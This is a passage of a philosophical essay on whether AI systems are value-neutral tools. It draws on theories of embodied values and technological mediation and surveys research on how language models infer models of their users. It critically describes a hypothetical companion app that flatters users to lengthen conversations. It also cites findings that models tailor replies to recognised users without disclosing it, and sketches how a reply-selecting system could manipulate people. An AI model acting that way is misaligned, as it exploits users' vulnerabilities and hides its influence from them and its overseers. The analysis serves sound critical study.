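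One of Morrow's examples is harmless. A woman who lives three hours from New York likes musicals, but seeing one on Broadway takes nine hours in all, so she goes to her local theatre. When a fast train cuts the total to five hours, she goes to Broadway instead. Industrial fishing gear also makes something easier, but with worse results. Each crew has a reason to catch more than its share, which is hard with a rod and easy with a trawler, and if every crew does it, the fish run out. Morrow similarly argues that entertainment that is always available makes it harder to choose anything with a more distant reward.

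One objection is that the fishermen are to blame. Morrow replies that wanting a good catch isn't vicious, and that only the total catch is harmful. The IEET essay accepts this only in part, since a fisherman who understands overfishing and carries on anyway seems to deserve some blame. The objection is weaker against users of a companion app. Someone who talks to the app late at night instead of phoning a friend has done nothing wrong. But if the friend does the same, each has one fewer person to phone, and neither could have foreseen this from their own conversations.

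Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, bases a general account on affordances. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or likely for someone in particular circumstances, as a chair affords sitting. Artefacts embody values, for Klenk, because people have reason to value what they afford. Klenk prefers this to accounts based on designers' intentions, such as van de Poel and Kroes's, because intentions are hard to discover and are fixed at the start, so on those accounts an artefact's values could never change. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, illustrates the difficulty of discovering intentions with two engineers who make identical objects for different purposes, so that nobody can tell from the objects which purpose counts. Heyndels replies to the objection about change that later users have intentions too, so an artefact's values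 can change if most of them put it to a different use.

The affordance account may attribute too many values to a tool. A knife affords both peeling and stabbing, so it seems to embody any value at all, which is close to calling it neutral. Tollon helps by grading affordances in two ways. They can be more or less meaningful to a person. The same path is a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another. Affordances also differ in force. A handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but the AK-47's design invites it more strongly. Defaults can have force too. Tollon cites a 37 percent rise in pension participation among eligible private-sector workers in the UK after schemes began to enrol people automatically, though workers could still opt out.

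An ordinary artefact may be more inviting to some people than to others, as a chair is to someone who is tired, but the artefact itself stays the same. An adaptive system can change what it offers, so that each user gets the suggestion most meaningful to them at the time of day when they are least likely to turn it down.

### A companion that keeps people talking

Suppose a company trains a companion app solely to make conversations as long as possible. The company has no other justification for this target, such as evidence that longer conversations make people feel better.

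Miller's principle applies directly. Keeping people talking is a value-laden function because it gives priority to an extra minute of conversation over whatever else the user might do with the evening. Performing it well requires features such as ending every reply with a question and bringing up a new topic when the user says goodnight, and the example stipulates that nothing else justifies these features. So the app embodies the value that the company places on time spent talking.

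Extending Miller's principle from physical features to patterns in a trained model seems a small step, since Miller already applies it to a phone chip that may have been built partly to smooth wrinkles in selfies. The condition about other justifications is harder to apply in practice, because a company can nearly always find a second reason for a feature after the fact. Ending a reply with a question, for example, is also good manners. An auditor would learn more by examining the training target than the replies, and by asking whether the company would keep that target if it discovered that long conversations made people lonelier.

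Suppose the app also adjusts to each user. It learns that a nurse on night shifts stays longest when it gives calm, practical advice, and that a student stays longest when it flatters him and argues about football. After six months the two copies have little in common. This makes Pitt's question about the stadium harder to answer. Miller replied that some meanings are objective because people share them, as a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill even if somebody doubts it. But only the student uses his companion, so there is no shared meaning to appeal to.

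We can still tell whose value a feature embodies by asking why the feature is there. The student's copy of the app flatters him because flattery made his conversations longer, and it would do something else if that worked better, whether or not he thinks flattery is good. The flattery therefore embodies the company's value, even though it fits him perfectly. If he tells the app to stop at eleven every night, and it does so even though this shortens the conversation by an hour, that feature embodies one of his own values. One copy can contain both kinds of feature, and an auditor can often separate them by checking what the app does when the user's wishes conflict with the company's target of longer conversations.

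Miller argues that values in artefacts are more than trivial because artefacts last. Moses's bridges are still standing, and in 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. An adaptive companion's target, such as keeping the user talking, can also last for years, even though the companion's behaviour can change in a week. If a user gets bored with one way of being kept talking, the companion will switch to another.

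The check fails if the student's values change. After a year he may really value talking until two in the morning, and say so. His wishes then no longer conflict with the company's target, and the app appears to embody his values, even if it produced them. Miller accepts that technology can shape people's idea of a good life, but the principle has no condition about where a user's values came from.

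Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) would reject the question of whose values the app embodies. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, they argue that values stay in people and that code is the wrong kind of thing to contain them. In an experiment they discuss, a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs reached fewer women than men. The platform auctioned each advertising slot, and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. No one would have found a bias against women by reading the code. Johnson and Verdicchio may be right about where values are located, and the case gives auditors a good reason to look beyond the code. But whether the value is in the app or in the company that runs it makes little difference to the student, who stays up until two in either case.

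### The encyclical and its critics

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (teaching letter) that deals with AI, Pope Leo XIV denied that technology is neutral, arguing that it takes on the character of "those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". The writer Antón Barba-Kay objected that this is just what people mean when they call technology neutral: it can be used for good or ill, and people must decide well. Michael Sacasas quotes the objection in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* and agrees with it.

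The objection is reasonable for the word "use" but less convincing for "devise" and "finance". According to the neutrality thesis, a thing is good or bad only because of how it is used. If an AI companion is designed to serve its investors' interest in long conversations, it has that character before anyone uses it, and a user's good intentions won't remove it. Pitt could still accept Leo's sentence in his own trivial sense, so the wording doesn't refute him. Mathias Risse of Harvard University reads the encyclical as concerned with something larger than misuse by bad actors: a system that increasingly subordinates human judgment to collecting data and steering behaviour. On that reading, Leo is not a neutralist, even if his sentence is loosely worded.

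Barba-Kay's second objection matters more for tool AI. The word "tool" suggests a few definite uses, whereas AI has as many uses as language and, like a drug, transforms "the very conditions of our choosing and thinking". Sacasas goes further, arguing that AI is an environment and that using it carefully offers no protection. If they are right, AI systems fail the ends condition very widely. But the evidence Sacasas gives is thin for such a broad claim. Much of it is a message from a reader at a very large company, which Sacasas admits is anecdotal, and a conversation with a computer scientist over lunch.

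### Values without goals

A sea dike carries the value of safety but has no goals, and the same could be true of an AI system. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, separate the claim that artefacts embody values from the more radical claim that artefacts are moral agents, and Tollon points out that an object doesn't act just because it affords an action. The companion passes the causal test for agency as long as the company keeps retraining it, but a fixed script with the same questions and changes of topic would carry the same value without having a goal. So refuting the neutrality thesis doesn't refute tool AI. In particular, it doesn't affect Karnofsky's argument about deception, which depends on the system having no goals, not on its being free of values.

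The ends condition is more vulnerable, but not every value in an artefact threatens it. People behind a sea dike already wanted to stay dry before anyone built it. The bench with bars stops a person from sleeping on it, but that person still wants to sleep. The woman who takes the fast train to Broadway always preferred the better show, and the train only makes it easier for her to see it. The microwave oven is a more worrying example. Tollon describes how it made frozen meals for one possible and eating alone much more convenient, and argues that people came to value eating alone more as a result. In that case, the microwave helped to change people's ends.

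The arguments against Pitt establish that some artefacts are like the dike, but not how many are like the microwave or whether a given companion app is one of them. Because tools can carry other people's ends as well, nobody can infer that a system serves its users' own ends merely from its being a tool. Anyone who makes that claim about a companion app has to know what its target is and what its users wanted before they started talking to it. It is difficult to find out what they wanted once they have been talking to it for a year.

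## How technologies shape the people who use them

Phones, clocks and cars affect what people notice and want long before they open a companion app. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's theory of technological mediation holds that technologies in general shape how their users perceive, act and choose. If Verbeek is right, the ends condition is hard even to state, because nobody has ends that are wholly independent of technology.

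*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) starts from the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone driving a nail into a wall attends to the nail and forgets the hammer until it breaks. Verbeek argues that the hammer helps to shape how that person deals with the world even while they are not paying attention to it.

### Ihde's four relations

Verbeek builds on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, the study of how particular technologies enter into people's experience. Ihde distinguished four relations that people have with technologies. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, illustrates them with everyday objects:

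- Embodiment. Someone looks through a telescope at the moon and barely notices the telescope.
- Hermeneutic, which means having to do with interpretation. Someone reads a thermometer to find out how warm a room is. They see a number and have to know what it means.
- Alterity, or otherness. Someone treats a doll rather as they would treat another person.
- Background. A ventilation system keeps the air moving, and nobody in the room thinks about it.

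Ihde held that a technology that strengthens one part of perception always weakens others. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees in a tree but lets the viewer tell whether the tree is healthy. Ihde also held that what a technology is depends on how people use it, which he called multistability. According to Verbeek, inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter to help people who were hard of hearing or blind, and other users then turned them into something else.

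### The scan and the gun

Verbeek's main example of a technology that shapes perception is obstetric ultrasound, which *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) discusses in detail. The scan shows the fetus at about the size of a newborn, floating free, without the mother's body. It also lets a doctor measure the thickness of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Expectant parents become what Verbeek calls "deciding parents", because continuing the pregnancy, whatever the scan shows, is now also a decision.

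Verbeek takes an example of how technologies shape action from the French anthropologist Bruno Latour. When an angry person who wants revenge holds a gun, that wish can become a plan to kill somebody. Latour argues that the gun changes the person, and that the gun also becomes something different in the hand of a person who wants revenge.

Verbeek concludes that a technology helps make both its user and the user's situation what they are. Without the scan, parents would not face a decision or see the fetus as a possible patient. The gun makes one terrible option much easier. These are large effects, but neither example clearly involves a change in what people ultimately want, so mediation is a much broader category than preference shift.

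Verbeek also distinguishes the influence of things from the influence of signs. A traffic sign slows drivers down because they understand it, whereas a speed bump would damage the car of a driver who had never seen one. A companion app works mostly through words, as a sign does, but some of what keeps people talking to it doesn't depend on what it says. For example, it answers within seconds at two in the morning, which friends rarely do.

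### Technologies that respond

FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a course text from the University of Twente, explains three relations that Verbeek later added for newer devices. In fusion, a technology merges with the body, as a cochlear implant does. In augmentation, it adds a second layer to what a person sees, as smart glasses do when they display facts about a building. In immersion, a person's surroundings sense them and act on them. Examples include a hospital bed that detects when a patient has fallen out and a "persuasive mirror" for doctors' waiting rooms, a camera and screen that use face recognition and the patient's medical record to show how the patient's face will look in five years if they don't stop smoking.

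The student whose companion app flatters him and argues with him about football can pass through nearly all of these relations in one evening. He dictates a message to a friend and thinks only about the friend while the app tidies his sentences, which is embodiment. He asks the app how his week went and reads in its summary that he has seemed low since Tuesday, as he might read a thermometer. When they disagree about a penalty, he treats the app as somebody to argue with. In the background, the app records how long he takes to answer, and it changes the subject when he goes quiet, which is a small case of immersion. If it ran on smart glasses and suggested remarks while he talked to a friend, that would be augmentation. Fusion would require connecting the app to an implant.

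Ihde's four relations can overlap as well as follow one another. Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, imagines a person sketching a garden on a tablet while a language model builds software around the drawing. Drawing the garden's pond involves all four relations at once: the stylus extends the hand, a slider shows the garden from spring to autumn, a note suggests a water filter much as another person might, and a simulation adds ripples to the water.

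Rost adds a relation called co-disclosure, in which the computer becomes a particular kind of device only as someone uses it. In one example, a user types "To Stephanie" on a blank page and the system turns the page into an email, though it had no email program before. Rost's examples are invented, so they show that the relations can overlap but not how often they do. They also illustrate a problem for anyone inspecting such a system, because there may be no finished device to inspect until a user starts work.

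Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, discuss cases in which people asked ChatGPT to describe them. One blogger found that the result "sounded like me without being about me". In their account, people typically begin by enjoying the feeling of being recognised and hardly notice the system. Then something in the portrait strikes them as generic or wrong, and they begin to examine the system, correct it, and post the results online. Over time they learn how to prompt it, while retraining and feedback change the model. The evidence is a handful of blog posts, discussion threads and earlier studies, and Longo and Kudina don't measure the mutual adaptation they describe. The cases do show that a person can move from one relation with a technology to another without changing devices.

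The shift matters for Karnofsky's argument because he assumes a hermeneutic relation, in which the user interprets the program's report before deciding anything. A student halfway through a quarrel with his companion is probably not reading its replies that way.

### From the stick to the neural network

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, doubts that a chat model can be an extension of its user in the way a hammer is. Vacura sorts technologies into stages:

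1. Sticks and hammers extend the limbs.
2. Levers and pulleys redirect the user's force.
3. Engines supply force of their own, but a crane operator still attends to the load and forgets the controls, much as a blind person feels the pavement at the tip of a cane.
4. Machines such as industrial robots have their own control logic, though an engineer can trace every movement to an instruction.
5. Neural networks produce outputs that nobody can fully predict or explain.

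A sixth stage, conscious machines, is hypothetical.

Vacura compares the fifth stage to dogs. People can train a dog to serve human purposes well, as they do with guide dogs, but no amount of training makes it completely predictable. Neural networks are tools in the same limited sense. A system that anticipates and corrects a user's movement might still work like the cane, but a chat model mostly can't, because its own contribution keeps drawing the user's attention.

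The stages are useful to auditors because they track how well engineers can diagnose a system. Engineers can stop an industrial robot that behaves strangely, find the cause and trust it again, but they often can't do this with a large neural network. The stages don't track how a system affects its users, however. A neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes belongs to the fifth stage, yet it doesn't change what people want. A short program of written rules, which belongs to the fourth, could record which messages kept the student awake and send him more of them. The comparison with dogs also leaves out the company behind the system. A dog learns mainly from the people it lives with, whereas a companion app may have learned from millions of strangers what keeps a person talking.

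### Freedom under influence

If technologies shape people's choices, those choices may not seem free. This worry came up in the Netherlands when Verbeek's teacher Hans Achterhuis proposed that people should deliberately build moral demands into objects. With a water-saving showerhead, for example, nobody has to tell people not to waste water. Critics objected that people steered by objects do not act freely, and that engineers would end up making decisions that belong to democratic politics.

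Verbeek answers that laws limit freedom too, and that few people object to a speed bump on a street where children play. Technologies influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so designers might as well try to make the influence good. Verbeek concedes the point about democracy, since legislatures debate laws but nobody votes on the design of a showerhead. He proposes bringing users, pressure groups and others with a stake into the design process to discuss how the product may change its users as well as whether it works.

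Verbeek developed the idea of freedom further in the book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) and defended it in a symposium that Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. He distinguishes freedom from autonomy, the absence of outside influence, which nobody has. Freedom is the ability to take up a relation to the influences on one's life, by understanding what a technology does and getting involved in how it does it. Parents who know what a scan measures, and what kind of decision they may have to make because of it, are freer in this sense than parents who only attend the appointment.

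This suggests reading the ends condition as a requirement that users can find out how a particular system influences their wishes, and can change that influence if they dislike it. That is more workable than requiring that their wishes arose without any help from technology. A speed bump does well by this standard because drivers can see it, know what it is for, and can complain to the council.

### Objections to the theory

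Mediation theory often relies on descriptions of what it is like to use a technology, and people's experiences differ. A pregnancy scan may make one woman feel closer to the baby and frighten another. Miller asks whether claims about values in technology have factual content or are just a figure of speech, and the same question applies to claims about mediation. *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* offers part of a reply, attributing to Ihde the view that no experience is purely subjective because bodies, materials and culture always enter into it. That may explain why people's reports differ, but it doesn't show what to conclude from them.

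A better reply is that many of the theory's claims don't depend on such reports. Verbeek points out that revolving doors, which designers introduced to keep out draughts, also keep out people in wheelchairs. Anyone can check this without asking people how they experience the door. The claim that an app has changed what a student wants from his friends is harder to check.

Other critics think Verbeek spreads agency too widely. When one person shoots another, Verbeek locates the agency in the person and the gun together. Martin Peterson replied in the symposium that the Matterhorn also opens up new experiences to the people who climb it, so by Verbeek's criteria the mountain would share in agency too. Arzroomchilar and Novotný imagine Mary, who kills a man she hates with either a gun or a sharp stone she finds on the ground. If Mary and the gun form a moral agent, so do Mary and the stone.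 They also object that the theory gives no reason to consider a self-driving car closer to a human being than a pencil is.

Verbeek answers that moral action comes from humans and things together, so neither is a moral agent on its own. People can admit that a device influenced them and still take responsibility for what they did. Peterson had allowed that artefacts, unlike mountains, have a history of human intentions. Verbeek replied that this history can't fully explain the effects of ultrasound, because nobody developed it to change decisions about abortion.

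Ibo van de Poel, another contributor to the symposium, gave a simpler account, comparing technologies to laws, which shape what people do and matter morally but needn't be called agents. He added that a whole can have a property its parts lack, so the fact that a person can think doesn't imply that the person's leg can. Van de Poel seems right, because everything Verbeek says about parents making decisions remains true if the scanner has no share in anybody's agency. The narrower use of "agent" is also more informative for questions about tool AI, because the causal test distinguishes a gun from an AI companion that its company keeps retraining.

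Pavanini objects to the theory's treatment of humans. Verbeek holds that people and technologies shape each other from the start. But when writing about implants and antidepressants, Verbeek claims that technology has now begun to interfere with human nature, as if some part of it had previously been untouched. Pavanini doubts that such a part ever existed, and doesn't see why a modern antidepressant should merge with a person when a traditional herbal infusion doesn't. Pavanini prefers the view of the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk that technology helped make human beings what they are through evolution. Once early humans depended on stone tools, for instance, those who were good at making them were more likely to leave descendants.

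This is a fair criticism of how Verbeek describes implants, but it has little effect on the rest of the theory. In the symposium, Verbeek called humans and things "distinct, but never separated", and that distinction is enough for most purposes. To find out whether an app changed the student, one can compare him with himself before he installed it, or with similar students who never did. This doesn't require knowing what he would have been like without any technology.

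Critics also object that mediation theory studies one person with one device and ignores institutions and power. Longo and Kudina reply that even private exchanges with a chatbot soon become public, as people post their portraits, compare them, and joke that the system says the same thing about everyone. They conclude that the politics of AI lies more in these shared judgements than in hidden code. Their cases show that users are not alone with the device, but they don't settle the question of power. Users may learn from a discussion thread that an app flatters everyone without learning that the company rewards the app for doing so.

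### AI as an environment

Michael Sacasas argues that AI is an environment, not a tool, and takes much of the idea from two earlier critics of technology. Ivan Illich came to believe that around the middle of the twentieth century, the age of tools had given way to an age of systems. As Sacasas explains the difference, a person can pick up a tool and put it down, but nobody can stand outside a system. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan held that a medium alters people's habits of perception whatever its content, and that the content mainly distracts them from noticing the change.

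Sacasas also quotes the writer Charley Johnson, who warns that someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still reach a conclusion they wouldn't have reached alone. Johnson thinks asking the model to argue against the user doesn't solve this, because the counterargument is another fluent framing that the user didn't come up with. If Johnson is right, human review protects people less than Karnofsky hoped. Verbeek's kind of freedom also becomes harder to achieve, because a person trying to understand the AI's influence is already under it.

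Sacasas's title, *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, overstates the difference between the environment view and mediation theory, which already describes environments through background relations and immersion. The environment view adds attention to scale. The student can delete his companion, so by Illich's test it is still a tool for him. But if most of his friends spend their evenings with companions of their own, he lives in a different social world whether or not he has the app. Sacasas's claim is therefore more convincing about AI in general than about any one product. Electricity and roads, however, also surround people who never chose them, so being an environment doesn't make a technology unsafe.

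### What adaptation adds

Mediation theory as a whole has the same difficulty. If every technology shapes its users, even a hammer, then finding that an AI system does so can't separate safe tools from unsafe ones. Almost nothing would count as a tool if tools had to leave people unchanged. If "tool" meant anything that mediates, companion apps would belong to the same category as hammers and ultrasound scanners, and calling a system a tool would not indicate that it was safer. A useful category has to depend on how a system shapes people rather than whether it does.

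Like a companion app, a couch can be designed so that people grow attached to it. The Dutch collective Eternally Yours worried that people throw things away long before they wear out. One of its designs, by Sigrid Smits, is a couch with a hidden pattern in its velour that slowly appears with use, so the couch becomes more interesting with age instead of merely shabby. The couch and the app differ in three ways.

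**The app's influence differs from person to person.** Every buyer of the couch gets the same hidden pattern, but the app flatters the student and gives a nurse calm, practical advice. This makes it harder for people to warn one another about the app, because two users can give opposite accounts of it and both be right. A reviewer who tries it for a week learns mainly how it treats reviewers, which may differ from how it treats other users.

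**The user's response changes the app's influence.** The couch's pattern appears because people sit on it, and an owner's boredom doesn't produce a different one. The persuasive mirror differs from patient to patient, but nothing in the FutureLearn description suggests that it checks who gave up smoking and adjusts the next picture. An app that adapts to reactions does make that kind of adjustment, which is a particular problem for Verbeek's idea of freedom. Once a driver understands a speed bump, that understanding stays accurate. But if the student realises that flattery keeps him up at night and stops responding to it, the app can use that change as data and may move on to something he hasn't noticed yet, in which case his understanding is out of date partly because he acted on it.

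A company may select the app's behaviour for its effect on users. Both the intention and the selection have precedents. Smits chose the couch's pattern for its expected effect, and Verbeek describes all technological development as a process in which designers produce variations and markets and regulations determine which survive. But people buy a couch before they have had time to become attached to it, so its sales are at best indirect evidence of attachment. A company that rewards long conversations is selecting for something much closer to attachment.

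An app can have some of these differences without the others. One that only remembers facts about its users will treat them differently without learning what influences them. Selecting an app's behaviour based on millions of users' reactions can favour a manipulative habit, even if the app treats everyone alike.

These differences are not harmful in themselves, because an ordinary eye test has all of them. The optician tries lenses that suit one patient, changes them after each answer, and keeps the pair that works best. Nobody minds, because the patient came in wanting to see better, and the optician goes by the patient's own judgement of whether the letters are clearer. The companion app goes by how long the student keeps talking. He might keep talking because the conversation is good for him, or because he is lonely and the app has learned when he is least likely to stop, and the number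 of minutes is the same in both cases.

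## How an AI system forms a model of its user

The student's messages might show whether he is lonely, but the number of minutes he spends talking does not. An app built to help him and an app built to keep him talking would both need to detect loneliness, so both need a user model. Karnofsky's tool needed one too, because its first line of code had to work out what the speaker wanted.

### From messages to inferences

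The software around a model can also add information, beyond the messages, bookings and history that the planner draws on. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the text the model reads.

A language model can infer things about a user that the user never said. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, as if the user were French. Choi and colleagues call this assumption a "revealed belief", because it shows in how the model answers other questions. The assumption can be wrong, since many people who mention the Eiffel Tower are on holiday. Researchers can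 therefore check a user model against the facts about the person or against the system's behaviour, and the two checks may give different results.

### Looking for the user inside the model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two language models write thousands of conversations in which one side played a user of a given age, gender, education or social class. They fed the conversations to Llama2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and trained probes to read each attribute from the model's internal activity. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time.

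The probes' accuracy can't establish that Llama forms a user model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it identified the user's attribute correctly 92 to 98 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues had told the role-playing models to make the attribute show, so the answer was more or less in the text. Garg adds that this doesn't show that Llama lacks a user model.

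Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments is more convincing. They shifted the model's internal activity towards different user attributes and asked it 30 questions for each. The answers changed in the intended direction at least 93 percent of the time. For example, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct ones.

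The researchers then built a dashboard that showed people the user attributes the probes detected and let them change those attributes. Among 19 participants, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time after six turns. Over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (58.6 percent) than for men (70.4 percent). One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the dashboard correctly displayed the mistaken assumption the chatbot was acting on.

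Later researchers have mostly tried to recover a model's beliefs about its user, whether or not those beliefs are correct. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation and treated the answers as the beliefs to recover. The questions covered 13 attributes, including mood, intent and trust in AI. Probes trained on messages with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Choi and colleagues trained a second language model to read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and describe it in words. On real conversations, the second model gave the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time and matched Llama's revealed belief 73 percent of the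 time.

These are small open models, and leading assistants can probably infer more about their users. For an auditor, the system's revealed estimate of a user is more useful than the truth about that user, because a planner that wrongly classifies someone as lonely will still treat them as lonely.

### Moods

Mood is harder to test, because sad people tend to use sad words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal pattern typical of each. They then gave it a message from a user who had just taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose, so the wording stayed nearly identical. The emotion patterns changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

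The patterns track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, rather than keeping a lasting record of how a particular user feels. The current speaker and the other speaker have separate patterns, and Claude can recover an earlier mood by looking back over the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues took these readings just before Claude's reply. A pattern for "loving" was active in all twelve of their emotional scenarios, from a dog's death to a break-in, so some of what they measured was probably the tone of the coming reply. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), Zhang and Zhong found that the emotional tone of a text remained detectable for hundreds of tokens (word fragments) afterwards.

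### What the system keeps

According to *AMemGym* (2026), an assistant can hold information about a user in the text of the current conversation, in notes in an external store, or in the model's parameters.

A model's estimate of its user can change quickly during a conversation. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small Llama model switched its estimate of the user's age group immediately when a message announced that someone else had taken over, and typically within about one turn when there was no announcement.

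According to *PersistBench* (2026), software extracts short notes about the user from past chats, and many products then put all of them in front of the next question. A fact can therefore easily turn up where it doesn't belong. For example, the planner might bring up the user's loneliness when the user asks for a dentist. *PersistBench* tests for this kind of leakage, and for memories that make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests.

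According to the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), storing information about a user in a model's parameters is less suitable when the user changes over time, because updating the parameters often requires retraining. Users also can't read or delete information stored this way as they could a note.

A readable note can still be wrong. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the user's profile and keeps revising it from ongoing chats. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) compared a model's internal groupings of such written profiles with the genres that 1,500 users mostly reviewed. The groupings followed the profiles' wording and matched the users' tastes no better than chance. Notes also go out of date, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) criticises existing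 memory tests for assuming that they don't. For example, a planner that relies on a note from the spring will keep consoling a user who has since made friends.

### From the user model to the reply

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five films and differed only in small cues, such as a cultural reference or a hobby. Cues associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users had no significant effect in any. In the conditions with strong effects, the films changed more when the internal difference between the two conversations was larger (correlation up to 0.87). When Yan and colleagues removed the internal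 signal for race from one model, it recommended fewer films associated with the user's apparent race, while removing a random signal did almost nothing. Telling a model to ignore demographics was often less effective and sometimes backfired.

However, the models may not have inferred anyone's race. A user who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black culture because the model is continuing the topic, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Deleting a supposed inference could therefore also make the model less responsive to the topic the user raised.

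A model's inferences about a user's income and intent also affect its replies. When Holmov and colleagues changed a model's inference about income from middle to low, it recommended cheaper travel. Changing the inferred intent affected how readily it refused requests.

Users can't count on a system to disclose any of this. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 5 percentage points. Across the main experiments, Claude mentioned recognising the user in its visible reasoning in under 1 percent of trials. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier research which found that models don't admit to such tailoring, so asking them doesn't solve the problem.

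### Three meanings of "what the user wants"

Even a perfectly accurate description of the user wouldn't determine how the planner should answer, because "what the user wants" is ambiguous. It can mean what the user picks in the moment when given options, what they say they want, or what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

Suppose the user told the planner in March that they wanted to make friends in the city and needed a push to go out. At eight on a Friday evening in May, they write that it has been an awful week and ask to talk.

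A planner that models the user from momentary choices would start a conversation, because the user has chosen conversation over going out on most Fridays. It would ask about the user's week and keep asking questions until the user fell asleep.

A planner built on stated wishes would bring up the request from March and mention a nearby quiz night that welcomes people who come alone. But tonight's message is also a stated wish, so the planner needs a rule for which one to follow. If it always follows the latest one, it will behave much like the planner built on momentary choices.

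To act on a considered preference, the planner would have to estimate what the user would choose if they were rested and knew how both evenings would turn out. It might listen for twenty minutes and then suggest phoning an old friend, or it might conclude that the user does need a night in after such a week.

Considered preferences seem closest to what people mean by serving someone's ends, but they are the hardest to check because they are hypothetical, whereas choices and statements leave a record. A company could also cite them to justify overriding almost any user request. Systems are also worse at preferences than at facts. In a memory test that *MemMachine* (2026) reports, a system using GPT-5 scored 0.957 on facts about the user and 0.667 on the user's preferences. The planner would be safer if it used its estimate only to decide when to ask. It could remind the user of what they said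 in March and ask whether they still want a push tonight.

Observing what users enjoy is a poor substitute for asking them what they want. In *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 77.4 percent of users agreed that AI should offer other viewpoints or corrections when people discuss inaccurate topics, while 37 percent named validation and understanding as a main benefit. Someone can like feeling understood and still want to hear when they are wrong, but a system that learned only from what people enjoy could easily miss the wish for correction.

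### Measurements and manipulation

A user model can have no aim of its own, like the measurements a tailor takes to make trousers fit. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that language models learn to represent emotions partly because this helps to predict what people will write next, which requires no aim concerning the user. More accurate user models also tend to improve service. If a system keeps suggesting dresses to a man who doesn't want them, making its user model more accurate would help him more than weakening it.

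An AI system's model of its user can include information useful for manipulation, such as when the user is tired or which compliments persuade them to buy something. *Language Models Model Us* argues that a deceiver needs a strong model of the listener's beliefs, because saying something unbelievable loses the listener's trust. Holmov and colleagues' attributes include whether a user is looking for truth or for confirmation, which would be useful to both a good teacher and a swindler. Choi and colleagues warn that a model that tracks what its user knows might give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check.

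To manipulate a user, an AI system would need both a model of that user and a forecast of how they will react to each possible reply. The model might include that the user is lonely on Fridays, and the forecast that they will stop typing if the quiz night comes up. Researchers are already working on such forecasts. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) test whether models encode what follows their replies by having the models write the user's next message. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train simulators of how specific people respond, including their beliefs and emotions.

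The system would also need a target that scores reactions, such as minutes of conversation, and a step that selects the reply with the best expected score. If $m$ is the user model, $y$ a possible reply and $r$ a reaction, the whole calculation is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{r} P(r \mid y, m)\, V(r)$$

The tailoring system controls only its message, $m$. It uses $P$ to forecast the effect of each possible message and selects the one with the highest forecast value of $V$, its target. Unlike Karnofsky's program, it scores its own words by their effect on the reader, so the reader can no longer review the report before it affects them.

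Even this isn't always manipulation, since a doctor who chooses words that won't frighten a patient does something similar. Choi and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Most patients would endorse the doctor's tact, but few users would endorse a planner that left out the quiz night because mentioning it tends to end the conversation. The final requirement for manipulation is therefore a target that rewards influence whether or not the user would endorse it.

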